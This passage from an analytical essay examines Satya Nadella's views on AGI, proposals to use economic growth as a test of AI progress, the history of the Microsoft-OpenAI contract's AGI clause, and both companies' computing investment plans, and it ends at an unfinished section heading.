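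The theme was already months old in November 2026, when Nadella spoke to reporters after his keynote at Ignite, a Microsoft conference in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report of the discussion at length. "AGI-pilled" is slang for people who have become convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Nadella used the term more narrowly. He said he was AGI-pilled "at an economy level" and was interested in how the political economy would be organized around AGI.

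A reporter had asked about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was adding features that competed with Microsoft Office. Nadella said that competition between technology firms was too narrow a way to look at it, because "the model has no limits". It could become a healthcare company or a bank, he said, and it could "take over the government". If a model learned everything it saw, he argued, human capital would collapse into token capital, and he asked what a firm would then be for. He also said that nobody could win an election in a democracy with only capital and no labor. If the world ended up with one firm, "then it's over, right?", he said, and even the reporter would be some kind of affiliate of Anthropic.

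Nadella did not define AGI, say that it had arrived, or say when it would. When asked whether models like Claude were conscious, he said he did not think so, though he was not dogmatic about it. He thought the most important problem was how to spread the technology widely through the economy.

Nadella had said much of this before. In February 2025 he said that democracy could not survive if capital earned a return and labor did not, and he already cared more about how widely people used AI than about which laboratory was ahead. The biggest change was in how he treated the prospect of a single winner. He said then of a winner-take-all market, "I just don't see it", because corporate buyers would want several suppliers, open-source models would provide a check and governments would step in. In November 2025 he agreed that one model learning everywhere would end the competition, but thought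 the evidence was against it. A year later he described almost the same scenario to reporters as a danger to everyone.

Nadella had also become more confident in AI's current abilities. In February 2025 he thought it could probably automate today's knowledge work. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 he considered it already capable enough for much office work and was urging companies to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model.

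Microsoft had a commercial reason for the warning, as it had for the June essay. It sells access to many companies' models and would lose more than most if one laboratory's model replaced the rest. The fear could still be sincere, and someone who thought AGI was impossible would have little reason for it. But people can worry about outcomes they consider unlikely, and Nadella did not say how likely he thought this one was.

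## Whether economic growth is a good test of AI progress

Nadella never precisely defined the growth test he proposed to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He variously gave the rate as 5% after inflation for rich countries, 7%, and 10% for the whole world. He did not say how long the growth had to last or how to tell whether AI had caused it.

An economy growing 2% a year takes about 35 years to double, but at 10% it takes only about seven.

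The test should also use growth after inflation, since a government could reach 10% growth in current dollars by printing money. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars, close to Nadella's 7%, but 4.3% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). And the growth would have to last for years to resemble an industrial revolution. The US economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the pandemic lockdowns.

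Sustained growth of 10% a year is very rare. China managed about that for three decades after 1980, and Japan came close from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, but both were catching up with richer countries by adopting existing technology. The world economy has never sustained that rate. It grew at about 5% a year in its best long stretch, from 1950 to 1973, and now grows at about 3%. Nadella asked for "Industrial Revolution type of growth", but economic historians generally put British growth in that period at around 2% a year or less, well short of 10%.

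Patel argued that adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy would depend on "something like AGI", because the world pays only about $60 trillion in wages. Compounding strengthens his argument. Five years of 10% growth would raise annual output from about $100 trillion to $161 trillion, an increase about as large as all the wages the world pays today. Growth that large seems unlikely unless machines did a large part of the work.

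### The case for the test

GDP growth is harder for an AI company to manipulate than a benchmark score. A laboratory can tune a model to a benchmark in weeks. Independent government statisticians compile GDP from surveys, tax records and company accounts, and overstating US growth by one percentage point would require more than $300 billion of fictitious output.

GDP also reflects whether people use AI. A model that solves very hard problems adds almost nothing to GDP if nobody uses the answers. And because GDP covers the whole economy, it is in one respect a better test than the AI revenue that Nadella watches at Microsoft. If one law firm uses Copilot to take clients from another, Microsoft and the first firm both earn more, but the economy may be no larger.

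By July 2026 Nadella was using growth to judge the investment boom as well. When Fareed Zakaria asked him on CNN whether AI was in a bubble, Stanciuc reports, Nadella did not deny it. He gave no growth rate this time, but said AI would drive productivity, which then had to become "very broad-based economic growth", or "we're not going to have this movie end well".

Economic growth is a better test of whether the AI investment boom will pay off than of whether AI has reached AGI. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. They will eventually need customers to cover that expense, and customers can spend more easily in a growing economy. But AI companies could earn good returns without much growth if their customers used AI mainly to cut wages.

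### Late and incomplete

The most serious objection to this test is that growth comes long after the technology. Nadella himself told Patel that growth came 70 years after the Industrial Revolution's technology.

Computers followed a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about the gap between heavy investment in computers and sluggish productivity figures. Anyone who judged computers by economic growth that year would have dismissed them less than ten years before US productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s.

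The test therefore cannot give warning. A new AI system might be able to do something dangerous on the day its developer finishes training it, and the growth figures would not reflect it. The figures for the current quarter would also still be subject to revision. The Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. Its August report, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and the figure is now 2.2%.

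GDP also leaves out most of what people get for free. Someone who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a letter and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot is $300 better off, but GDP falls by $300, at least until they spend the money on something else. If AI makes many services nearly free, measured growth could badly understate the benefit.

### When construction counts as growth

GDP can also overstate the benefit of AI, because building a data center adds to GDP even if no one ever uses the computers inside. Nadella seems to have foreseen this problem, since he told Patel that the growth "can't just be supply-side".

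Data-center spending adds less to US output than its total suggests, because statisticians subtract imports. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity at $44 billion, including $30 billion for hardware. If all the hardware were imported, it would add equally to investment and imports, and the two would cancel. At most $14 billion would then count toward US output, and slightly less in practice because some of that money buys land, which isn't new production.

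Estimates that ignore imports can be very large. In 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. His figure does not show what growth would have been without the AI boom, because some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses.

The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026. According to the first official estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). If equipment and software each make up about 2% of the economy, they contributed roughly 0.9 percentage points to the 3.4% growth first reported, again before subtracting imports. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's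 *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), called the net contribution "more modest" because of imports, and found that the main change from the previous quarter was companies adding to their stocks of unsold goods.

Data centers may also have displaced other building. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) blames data centers for crowding out homes, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if heavy borrowing for data centers helped keep interest rates up.

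Data-center construction can distort a small change in growth, but it could not raise world economic growth to 10%. The four biggest spenders plan about $700 billion in capital projects for 2026, or about 0.7% of the world economy. Construction also adds to growth only when spending on it rises from the year before, so building at a steady pace, however high, would add nothing.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

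The US economy grew by about 2.2% over the full year to September 2026, less than half of Nadella's 5% for rich countries and below the average of 3.1% that Hamilton gives for the period since 1947. The rate for the third quarter of 2026 was closer to Nadella's figure, at 4.3%, but one quarter is a poor guide. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), and about 2.1% and 2.2% in the next two quarters.

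Economic growth may already be slowing. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of the year.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, measures more directly what AI ought to change. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures came out before the upward revision to GDP, so they will probably rise a little. But 2.1% is about what the United States has averaged since the late 1940s. US economic growth has not reached any of the rates Nadella named, and world growth is further from 10% than US growth is from 5%.

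### Writing code and shipping it

AI has advanced furthest in software, so that industry should be one of the first to show higher output. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

The first AI coding tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Later agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and the newest work on tasks alone. Developers using all three made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes, but the gain shrank at nearly every step toward a finished product.

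| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge code into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair to AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without them, the gain in commits was about 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

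Even the extra releases may have done little for users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the study covered, but use of new apps did not rise in any of them. The apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. It dates from May 2026, before the latest models.

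These results support Nadella's kind of test. A company that counted lines of code could announce a seventeenfold gain while its customers saw 30% more releases or no change at all. The results also help explain why economic growth responds slowly to AI. People still had to review, test and launch what AI had written, and they did not get much faster at it.

### What divides the economists' forecasts

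Economists call such a step a weak link. They disagree about how many will remain, and their forecasts for the whole economy depend heavily on that number.

One of the lowest estimates is from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably take over by then, about 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. He based the cost saving on studies of early tools, and it now looks low, at least for programming. But even with four times the share of work and three times the saving, the gain would be only about 8% over the decade, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

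At the other end, some models assume AI can eventually do every task, including research. The supply of workers normally limits growth, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI can replace them everywhere, an economy can use its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output, and growth speeds up. In a 2025 model from Epoch AI that works this way, growth can rise well above 10% a year. Forecasters often reserve "explosive growth" for 30% or more.

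The assumption that divides the two camps is whether some necessary tasks stay with people. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort in software, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. (At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human effort to match.) They warn that their numbers may not hold in other industries. Borrowing the figure for the whole economy still gives a sense of scale:

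Output = [s × A⁻³ + (1 − s) × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

s is the share of tasks that AI does, A is the amount of AI work on each of those tasks, and H is the amount of human work on each remaining task. Both A and H start at 1. The power of 3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 3.

Suppose AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity. The first term in the formula falls to zero, and output rises by only 26% if the people who did those tasks stop working. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, H doubles and output rises to about two and a half times its original level. Over 20 years, these gains amount to between 1.2% and 4.7% a year. For output to grow 10% a year for 20 years, AI would have to take over about three quarters of all tasks if the displaced workers moved to other tasks, and 99.7% if they stopped working.

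The formula leaves out new investment and every other source of growth, but it shows that moving people into new work, which Nadella expects to happen, matters nearly as much as what AI can do. It also shows why economists who agree about next year's AI models can still disagree widely about growth.

### What the result would show about AGI

AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could exist for years without passing the 10% test. Much of what nurses, builders and drivers do is not purely cognitive. If half of all tasks were like this and robots could not do them, the calculation above would apply even with AGI, and growth would probably fall well short of 10%. Limited land, energy or minerals could also slow growth. Demirer and colleagues cite Korinek and Suh (2024), in which fixed resources like these can have this effect even as AI approaches AGI.

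Passing the growth test would be much stronger evidence than failing it. If the whole world grew at 10% for several years and was not recovering from a slump, machines would almost certainly be doing much of the work that people do now. But AGI or something near it would probably have existed for some time before then. Growth of 5% in rich countries would be weaker evidence, because a construction boom and good luck could account for part of it.

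The lack of faster growth so far is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 would both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. If growth were still about 2% in 2040, that would be strong evidence against the view that AGI would arrive by 2028 and then spread rapidly through the economy. It would be much weaker evidence against the view that AGI would arrive by 2028 but companies, courts and voters would take a long time to adjust, which is similar to how Nadella talks about the obstacles.

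## What the Microsoft-OpenAI contract said about AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies could not wait for growth figures to show whether that had happened, so they had to agree on who would decide and how much Microsoft would lose. The terms give some idea of what each company thought a declaration of AGI was worth. But Microsoft could lose as much from a false declaration as from a true one, so it had reason to bargain hard even if it thought AGI was far off.

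### The original clause

The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The definition follows OpenAI's 2018 charter almost word for word. A court would have had trouble applying it, because it gives no method for measuring economic value and no threshold for how much better than people the system must be.

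CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept the earlier models but lost access to the new ones. An early declaration therefore favored OpenAI, though less so at first, because Azure was its only cloud provider and OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's computers to run the new system.

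Microsoft probably thought in 2019 that it was giving up very little. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. In internal emails from around January 2018, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". By 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted the deal because he was worried about Google's lead in training models. Amy Hood expected Microsoft to make money mainly from OpenAI's use of Azure. Neither reason depended on owning AGI. Some executives doubted the clause but accepted it anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Windows Central relayed.

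The clause became riskier for Microsoft as the company built more of its products on OpenAI's models. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure the resulting intellectual property.

### AGI as $100 billion in profit

The Information reported in December 2024 that the partners had adopted a more concrete test in 2023. According to its report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

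The contract's test, like Nadella's growth test, was based on economic results, but it was far easier to pass. The $100 billion is 1% of what 10% growth would add to the world economy in a year.

Most of the $100 billion would probably have gone to Microsoft. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo at the trial in which Brad Smith projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. If the memo and the contract counted the same profits, the test protected Microsoft's return more than it defined intelligence. The protection was imperfect because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that they were.

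A late declaration of AGI suited Microsoft, and the profit test should have made an early one very unlikely. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Yet Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration, and Fortune (2025) described the decision as OpenAI's alone. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but Windows Central pointed out that the case might have taken a very long time. Either Microsoft doubted that the profit test would hold up in court, or the board had kept a separate right to declare AGI under the older definition.

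Accounts also conflict over what Microsoft would have lost. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The companies' next agreement suggests otherwise, since they presented Microsoft's access to models built after AGI as new.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft negotiated that agreement from a strong position. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, but the 2019 deal let Microsoft veto changes to OpenAI's structure. A financing led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts the amount at risk at up to $10 billion.

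The companies announced the result on October 28. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion. Its share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal it had received in January 2025. That right had little value to Microsoft because it was already turning down much of OpenAI's work.

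OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, but under the companies' own wording, the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a claim. The Decoder complained that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

If the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose three things:

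- its share of OpenAI's revenue
- its exclusive license, along with Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models
- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI still stood to benefit from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, but a declaration would no longer end Microsoft's access to the technology its products relied on.

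The panel protects Microsoft mainly against a false declaration of AGI, while the rights to models built after AGI also protect it if the declaration is true. A company that was certain AGI would not arrive by 2032 could have settled for the panel. Microsoft negotiated for both, which is modest evidence that it thought real AGI was possible by then. The evidence is only modest because a panel can make mistakes, and a careful lawyer would ask for both protections anyway.

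OpenAI also worried about who would reach AGI first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but until AGI was declared, the agreement limited how much computing power it could use on AGI models developed with OpenAI's intellectual property. The limits were well above what the leading models of the time had needed, so they would matter only if Microsoft tried to build a much larger model.

OpenAI's old structure capped Microsoft's return, and GeekWire reports that the new one removed the cap. Microsoft would now lose some contract rights if OpenAI reached AGI, but its 27% stake could become far more valuable.

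### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition. If OpenAI declared AGI and the claim was verified, Microsoft would lose the same things as before, but a declaration had probably become more attractive to OpenAI. Azure still had the exclusive right to host most of the interfaces through which developers reached OpenAI's models, even for work OpenAI did with Amazon, and a verified declaration would have ended that right.

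Two months later, on April 27, the companies removed the exclusivity without any declaration of AGI. Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Information later reported that the cap was $38 billion.

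The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, both took the phrase about technology progress to mean the clause was over, and they are very likely right about the parts that involved the most money. The exclusive rights that would have ended with AGI no longer exist, and the payments no longer depend on it. Field also says the panel is gone. But the announcement does not cover Microsoft's access to research methods or the limits on its computing power, both of which had depended on AGI, so some small part of the old clause could survive.

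For the main terms, nobody has to declare AGI any more, and neither company gains from an early or a late declaration.

The revenue share that AGI could have ended was fairly small for Microsoft. Payments of $38 billion, spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2030, come to about $2 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The payments would therefore be about a fifth of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI and a little over 2% of its total revenue. Under the 2019 terms, by contrast, a declaration of AGI could have left Microsoft without access to the next generation of models for Copilot.

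### Nadella's interest in dismissing AGI claims

Those older, harsher terms were still in force in February 2025, when Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones. OpenAI had announced its restructuring plan less than two months earlier, and the two companies were about to negotiate over all of their rights. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have wanted to argue that the declaration meant nothing, as Nadella had already said publicly of such claims.

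The contract also gave Nadella a reason not to say AGI was near, even if he thought it was, because OpenAI could have quoted him in a lawsuit. His refusal to give a date is therefore weaker evidence of what he expected than the same refusal would be from someone without such a contract.

Nadella probably meant the remark anyway. He could have attacked OpenAI's right to judge its own work without including Microsoft in the criticism or proposing a growth test. The test did nothing for Microsoft's legal position, because the contract had its own definition of AGI. Sam Altman, whose company would have gained from a declaration, called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder reported. If the contract alone explained what the two men said, Altman should have defended the term.

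Nadella's comments in October 2025 that nobody was close to AGI are less helpful as evidence. Microsoft had just secured access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but a declaration of AGI could still have ended its revenue share and exclusivity.

Nadella's statements after April 2026 are better evidence of his views, because Microsoft no longer had much to lose from a declaration of AGI. In July he was still judging AI by economic growth, though he was answering a question about a bubble rather than AGI. In November he called himself "AGI-pilled", which he might have been more reluctant to do while the clause was in force. He still gave no date for AGI, so the contract cannot have been his only reason for avoiding one.

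### Why the companies dropped the clause

The April terms can be read as a bet on when the panel would have verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft about $8 billion every year, reaching the reported $38 billion cap at the end of 2030. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have received about $14 billion if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, or about $79 billion if verification had come at the end of 2035. Under the new terms, it gets $38 billion in either case. On these figures alone, Microsoft should have wanted the change if it expected verification before 2031, and OpenAI should have wanted it if it expected verification later.

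That would mean Microsoft expected AGI sooner than OpenAI did, the reverse of the usual view, but the companies changed too many other terms at once to be sure. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft no longer had to share its own revenue. Both may also have been willing to give something up for certainty. Field notes that OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public, and a contract that could change on an unnamed panel's decision would have been awkward to explain to new shareholders.

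The clause was worth almost nothing if both companies expected AGI only after 2032, and they could drop it with little loss. If both expected AGI within a year or two, Microsoft had a strong reason to lock in the payments. OpenAI had much less reason to agree, because it could have waited, declared AGI and stopped paying. It might still have agreed if it thought the panel would reject the declaration or Microsoft would sue.

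A simpler explanation is that the clause had become unworkable. Six months after creating the panel, the companies had not said publicly how it would judge AGI, and The Decoder found no sign in their leaders' joint podcast that the two men shared a definition or a timeline. As AI improved, it would have become easier for OpenAI to make a plausible claim of AGI and for Microsoft to dispute it. The exclusive rights had to end anyway once OpenAI needed to sell through other clouds, which left only the revenue share and a few lesser terms dependent on AGI. Replacing that condition with a date and a cap was an obvious way to avoid a lawsuit, whatever either company believed about AGI.

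Under the April terms, how long Microsoft can use AGI still depends on when OpenAI builds it. If OpenAI builds it in 2031, Microsoft can use it for a year or two before the license runs out. After that, Microsoft will need a new agreement, another supplier or models of its own.

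## How OpenAI's buildout differed, and what the difference shows

In October 2024, a few months into Microsoft's leasing freeze, OpenAI's leaders told some employees that the company would stop relying on Microsoft alone for data centers and chips. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, and its leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly, according to Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati in *OpenAI Leaders Say Microsoft Isn’t Moving Fast Enough to Supply Servers*. Over the next two years, OpenAI signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of them with other suppliers.

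OpenAI may have expected much more of AI than Microsoft did, but the contracts alone cannot establish this, because OpenAI was mostly committing other companies' capital while Microsoft was committing its own.

### What each company committed to

OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion of computing over about five years. It starts in 2027, according to Techzine, and requires 4.5 GW of power, according to Martindale, who cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle now total 6 GW, most of it still in development, according to 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*. At the same price per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $400 billion, close to the $420 billion SemiAnalysis counted.

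OpenAI has also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, with no published schedule, and $138 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years. Smaller contracts with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras add $42.4 billion. The total is $730.4 billion, according to an investors' tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which counts some contracts at their maximum value.

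OpenAI's overall spending plans have changed several times. In October 2025 The Information reported a budget of $450 billion for servers through 2030. The next month Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was giving investors a figure of about $600 billion, but an investor presentation in July put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gives a different July figure, $750 billion by 2030. The two July figures may not count the same things.

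The February figure is less than half the earlier one, but it covers a shorter period. If OpenAI's spending grew by 23% a year, the first five years of an eight-year, $1.4 trillion program would cost about $600 billion. OpenAI may have cut its plans in early 2026, or it may mostly have stopped quoting spending for the later years.

Microsoft's spending plans are closer to OpenAI's than the headlines suggest. In the spring Microsoft forecast $190 billion in capital spending for 2026. By October it had lowered the forecast to about $170 billion, mostly because of its accounting change. At those rates it would spend between $850 billion and $950 billion in five years, while OpenAI's highest recent forecast is $856 billion. The totals overlap, since some of Microsoft's data centers serve OpenAI, and OpenAI's figure includes its suppliers' profits. Still, the companies differ more in how they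 expect to pay for their plans than in how much they plan to spend.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plan | Capital spending in 2026 of $190 billion (spring forecast) or about $170 billion (October forecast, after the accounting change) | $750 billion or $856 billion on computing, in forecasts from July 2026 |
| Contracts to buy computing from others | About $71 billion | About $730 billion |
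| Length of commitments | Pre-leases of one to 20 years | About five years with Oracle, eight with Amazon |
| Who owns most of the chips | Microsoft | Its suppliers |
| Where the money comes from | Profits from existing products | Customers, investors and suppliers' borrowing |
| What its chief executive expects | Gives no date for AGI and wants most spending to follow demand | Set a goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

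Altman's private ambitions went much further than the contracts. The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* reported that he had talked inside OpenAI about having 250 GW by 2033, about a third of peak US electricity use. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $11 trillion to build. At the earlier figure of $10.4 billion in annual rent per gigawatt, customers would have to pay $2.6 trillion a year, more than 4% of all wages paid worldwide today.

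No ordinary software business could earn that much, so the 250 GW target is good evidence that Altman expected, or at least hoped for, something like AGI within eight years. The signed contracts are much weaker evidence, because a company with a popular product and too few servers would want many of those contracts even if it didn't expect AGI. In September 2026 an unnamed source told the New York Times that OpenAI was still very short of computing power.

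Nadella has given a reason to discount the laboratories' public forecasts. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about their projections of $100 billion in annual revenue by 2027 or 2028, he said an independent laboratory had to "put some numbers out there" to raise the money for its computing bills. He thought it was good that somebody was taking the risk. Fundraising explains Altman's 250 GW figure less convincingly, since he gave it to colleagues.

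### Whose money was at risk

OpenAI got a large data center in Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, without paying to build it. The developer Crusoe, which had mostly mined cryptocurrency, put up the buildings. Oracle leased them for 15 years, equipped them with Nvidia's chips and rented the computing power to OpenAI on five-year contracts. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) estimate in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's leases were worth $15 billion to $20 billion in total, and that OpenAI would pay Oracle close to $10 billion a year. When Oracle signed the first lease in mid-2024, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year and it was losing a great deal of money.

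Oracle thus took on two risks that OpenAI avoided. If OpenAI leaves after five years, Oracle will owe another ten years' rent, or $10 billion to $13 billion. If OpenAI cannot pay at all, Oracle will also be left with the chips, which would cost about $26 billion for a site of this size at the prices Epoch AI gives. The chips are the larger risk, though the rent has attracted more comment.

Oracle has borrowed heavily and sold shares to pay for the buildout. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise up to $50 billion and said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise the money to meet its commitments. Oracle's shares opened higher that day but closed lower. In *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the fall to that statement, which reminded investors that the customer was OpenAI.

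The doubts remained in November. After another sale of debt and shares, which raised $20 billion, Oracle said that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026) noted in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle did not say which reports it meant and posted the statement a minute after the stock market closed. Oracle does not expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

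OpenAI's other backers have sometimes offered less than they first announced, so OpenAI may end up carrying more of the risk itself. Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The Stargate venture, announced with a goal of $500 billion, still had no staff in February 2026, The Information reported. In July, OpenAI raised its forecast for computing spending to $750 billion, partly because it was building more of its own data centers while Stargate struggled, according to 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026).

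OpenAI also expects its customers to pay most of its computing bill. The July presentation put OpenAI's cash losses at $278 billion. If that covers the same years as the $856 billion for computing, OpenAI must be counting on at least $578 billion from sales.

### Doubts inside Microsoft

Some Microsoft executives thought it might be "physically impossible" for Oracle to deliver the promised 4.5 GW by 2032, according to two insiders cited by The Information in October 2025. The executives also thought the project could go over budget, because Nvidia had not yet set prices for the chips needed. Wallstreetcn's *What is "cunning and shrewd" Microsoft thinking while watching OpenAI support Oracle?* (2025) summarizes The Information's report.

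These are anonymous remarks about a rival, and the people quoted had a reason to make Microsoft's refusal look wise. So far the evidence is mixed. Oracle says the Abilene campus is nearly complete, and the next one has all its permits and will receive its first chips within weeks. OpenAI's part of Abilene is about 1.2 GW and took around two and a half years. At that pace 4.5 GW would take more than nine years, but Oracle is working on several sites at once.

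Azure executives had privately concluded that no cloud company could deliver as much computing capacity as OpenAI wanted as quickly as it wanted. That judgment helped persuade Microsoft to loosen the exclusive agreement. If nobody could fill the orders, Microsoft would lose little by letting OpenAI place them elsewhere. A person could hold this view and still think AGI was close, since it concerns how fast data centers can be built and supplied with power.

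The Information's account also describes how much the two companies disagreed. Altman had asked Microsoft for several more gigawatts, and reportedly told a researcher that its refusal to build faster was the "biggest obstacle" to AGI. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, asked Altman what Microsoft should do if OpenAI needed hundreds of gigawatts, at a cost of trillions of dollars. OpenAI's team answered that Microsoft could build the capacity itself or let willing suppliers do it.

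Amy Hood and her staff warned repeatedly that meeting all of OpenAI's demands could leave Microsoft with data centers that never paid for themselves. Regulators in the United States and Europe were also examining the partnership, and Nadella was wary of accusations that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Those accusations would have been more believable if Microsoft had refused to build what OpenAI wanted and also refused to let it go elsewhere.

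### Microsoft takes a site that OpenAI had declined

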